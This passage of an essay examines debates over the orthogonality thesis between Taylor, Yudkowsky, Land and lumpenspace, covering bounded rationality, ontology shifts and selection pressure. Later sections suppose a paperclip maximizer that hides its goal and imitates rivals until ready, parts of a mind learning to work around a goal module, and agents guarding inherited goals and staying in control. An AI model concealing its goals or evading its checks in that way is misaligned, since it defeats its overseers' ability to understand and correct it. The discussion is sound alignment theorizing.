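We could extend this trick to describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in what they believe it rewards. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor concludes that it probably affects values too.

The trick shows that there is more than one way to divide an ideal Bayesian agent into beliefs and values, but with any of these divisions, evidence changes only the beliefs. Suppose the agent sees evidence that is three times as likely in world A as in world B. The probabilities of A and B become 3/4 and 1/4 in the original description, and 6/7 and 1/7 in the altered one. The utilities in each description stay the same, and both descriptions still agree about every choice. Taylor considers this argument weaker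 than her argument from bounded rationality. She anticipates the objection that some part of an agent's beliefs might be orthogonal too, but doubts that a bounded agent has any such part.

Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips uses the same trick, because it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. She adds that as people became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would reward. That is true of people who want the payment, but an agent that wants the paperclips themselves doesn't need an opinion about aliens.

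### Agents too limited to be consistent

Taylor argues from bounded rationality that, in a complex world, perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences would take far more computing than any agent has, so agents of low intelligence will be inconsistent. More intelligent agents will remove inconsistencies that others could exploit, such as the circular preferences that keep Omohundro's traveller driving between three cities, so values change with intelligence. Taylor thinks this makes strong orthogonality false and also casts doubt on the weak form, because an agent with badly inconsistent preferences can't be very intelligent.

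However, consistency restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. Ten options make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one option in each pair. Only about 3.6 million of these (10!), or one in ten million, form a consistent ranking. Any of the ten options can still come first, so an agent that most wants to make paperclips can be as consistent as any other.

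At the other end of the scale, some agents are too simple to hold certain goals. One participant in a discussion of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* declares the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead" because some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world. But Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions of this kind, such as a thermostat that can't want a just society. Yudkowsky's condition about computational difficulty also covers the thermostat, because it couldn't work towards a just society even if it had some other reason to.

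Yudkowsky further replies in Arbital that by early 2017 researchers had exact designs for agents that reason under logical uncertainty and approve of their own future versions. These agents are hopelessly slow, with a computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider, but they work with any utility function. He concludes that anyone who thinks powerful agents must come to value all sapient life has to claim that we could make such a design efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips.

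Nobody has shown such a difference, but it is possible. The same article reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals can be stable in powerful bounded agents. For example, an agent that retrains parts of itself might be able to check progress only on goals defined directly in terms of its sense data. Goals that are good for people might then be among the unstable ones.

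### Possible agents and likely agents

Part of the dispute is about what the strong form means. Taylor takes it to claim that an agent's program should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. This fails if the program for intelligence and the description of the goal can share material. Suppose two goals each take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but the agent's intelligence already uses concepts that shorten one description to 900 bits. If we halve a program's weight for each extra bit, as AIXI does with its environments, the goal with the shorter description is 2^100 times as likely as the other.

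Strong orthogonality, as Yudkowsky formulates it, still holds in this example. The goal that shares nothing with the agent's concepts takes only its own 1,000 bits, so it adds no extra difficulty. But Taylor's reading is more useful for forecasting, because it distinguishes the goals we should expect from those that are merely possible.

*a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend the claim that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, and then reason as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. According to the essay, this mistake exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. A commenter on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggests a better question, which is how probable a set of values is given the environment in which an agent develops. If that environment consists only of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas,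 for instance, most successful agents may come to value cooperation.

Neither form of orthogonality answers this question. Nor does the obliqueness thesis, since Taylor has no way to measure how much values change.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A goal has to refer to something, and it is naturally stated in terms of what the agent thinks exists. More intelligent agents tend to replace those terms with more accurate ones, so Taylor expects intelligence and goals to be correlated. Her example is that evolution shaped people to care about things like food and social acceptance, not about anything in modern physics. She thinks paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence, and less natural far above it.

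One solution is to translate states described in the new terms into the old terms. If a function f does this, the agent can keep its old utility function U and score a new state s as U(f(s)). This works well if the new theory only adds detail. For example, learning that paperclips are made of atoms changes the count of paperclips only in a few borderline cases.

Other theories change the structure. Suppose an agent that believes in Newton's physics wants two clocks, one light-second apart, to strike at the same moment. It then learns about relativity, which implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether the clocks strike together. Clocks that strike together for an observer at rest relative to them strike 0.75 seconds apart for someone flying from one to the other at 60% of the speed of light. The agent can still choose an observer and make the clocks strike together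 for that observer, but its old goal doesn't specify which one. Taylor suggests that the agent could look for the translation that distorts the old theory least. But it would then need a way to measure distortion, and she regards the choice of measure as itself a preference.

This is her most convincing argument, because even a goal that seemed complete can turn out to have gaps. Two things limit its force. Designers can include a translation rule in the goal, such as "use the frame of the nearest clock". The rule may be arbitrary, but an agent that follows it is still possible. The difficulty also depends more on the goal and the new theory than on the agent's intelligence. People who wanted to synchronise clocks had the same problem when they learned about relativity, and being paid to synchronise them wouldn't have solved it. On Yudkowsky's account, such a difficulty comes from the goal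 itself, and wanting the goal for its own sake doesn't add to it. The difficulty would count against strong orthogonality if agents with certain goals had more trouble translating them than people hired to pursue the same goals.

### Land's convergence on intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land, whose blog inspired many of Taylor's arguments, defends a version of the diagonal view. Land holds that drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition are the only final goals that matter, rather than means to some other end, and that the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent. He argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one.

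In Land's main thought experiment, a pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse to trust intelligence, and that refusing is self-defeating because we have no better way to tell what is right. A commenter on Taylor's review of Land's work replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Taylor agrees that Land is overconfident, but thinks that years of such study would change Gandhi's values too.

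In 2025 the writer lumpenspace posted some of Land's essays on LessWrong. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-inventor of logical induction, replied that selection doesn't have to decide everything, since an immune system can defeat every infection and a world government could in principle choose the long-term future. Another commenter argued that if an agent's idea of itself includes ensuring some outcome X, preserving itself amounts to having X as a final goal.

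Lumpenspace made a more careful case in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but argues that a paperclip maker would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. The paperclip maker would have to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of each new theory, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against competitors without these burdens.

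A small disadvantage can matter in a long competition. If two agents start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a year and the other's by 9.9%, the first has about 2.5 times as much as the second after 1,000 years and about 8,900 times as much after 10,000. But a paperclip maker could avoid most of this disadvantage by waiting. It could store its definition of a paperclip, compete exactly as its rivals do, and update the definition only when it was ready to make paperclips. According to the essay, an agent can pursue intelligence purely as a means, but its goal would probably not last through repeated changes to its theories and to itself.

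A paperclip maker might also win before selection had time to work. The essay calls this the real crux and replies that even an agent with no rivals left would need great intelligence to stay in control. That reply doesn't explain why the agent would stop wanting paperclips, only why it would remain intelligent.

In the comments, one reader asked who holds the view that the essay attacks, since LessWrong writers have discussed changes of ontology for years. Others questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all. Thinking uses energy, so once all energy sources have been discovered, simple machines that copy themselves quickly might outcompete more intelligent ones. Ants, for example, have done very well without much intelligence. Taylor and others replied that intelligence often recovers the energy it uses, and that the winners of any large conflict would probably combine simple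 and intelligent parts.

Taylor also described how a goal could stop controlling a mind without any competition between agents. If a simple module scores possible futures while the mind's other parts become more intelligent, those parts could develop their own aims and learn to work around the module. A defender of orthogonality can accept this as a prediction about early AI systems and still expect a later system to settle on a final goal and protect it.

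The essay lists observations that would count against its argument, which makes it easier to test than Land's own writing. These include AI systems keeping their original training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, and self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherited.

Even if such systems seemed to value intelligence above everything else, we might be wrong about their goals. Taylor accepts that a paperclip maker could spend nearly all of its existence becoming more intelligent and start making paperclips only near the end of the universe. Until then, it could behave exactly as Land predicts.
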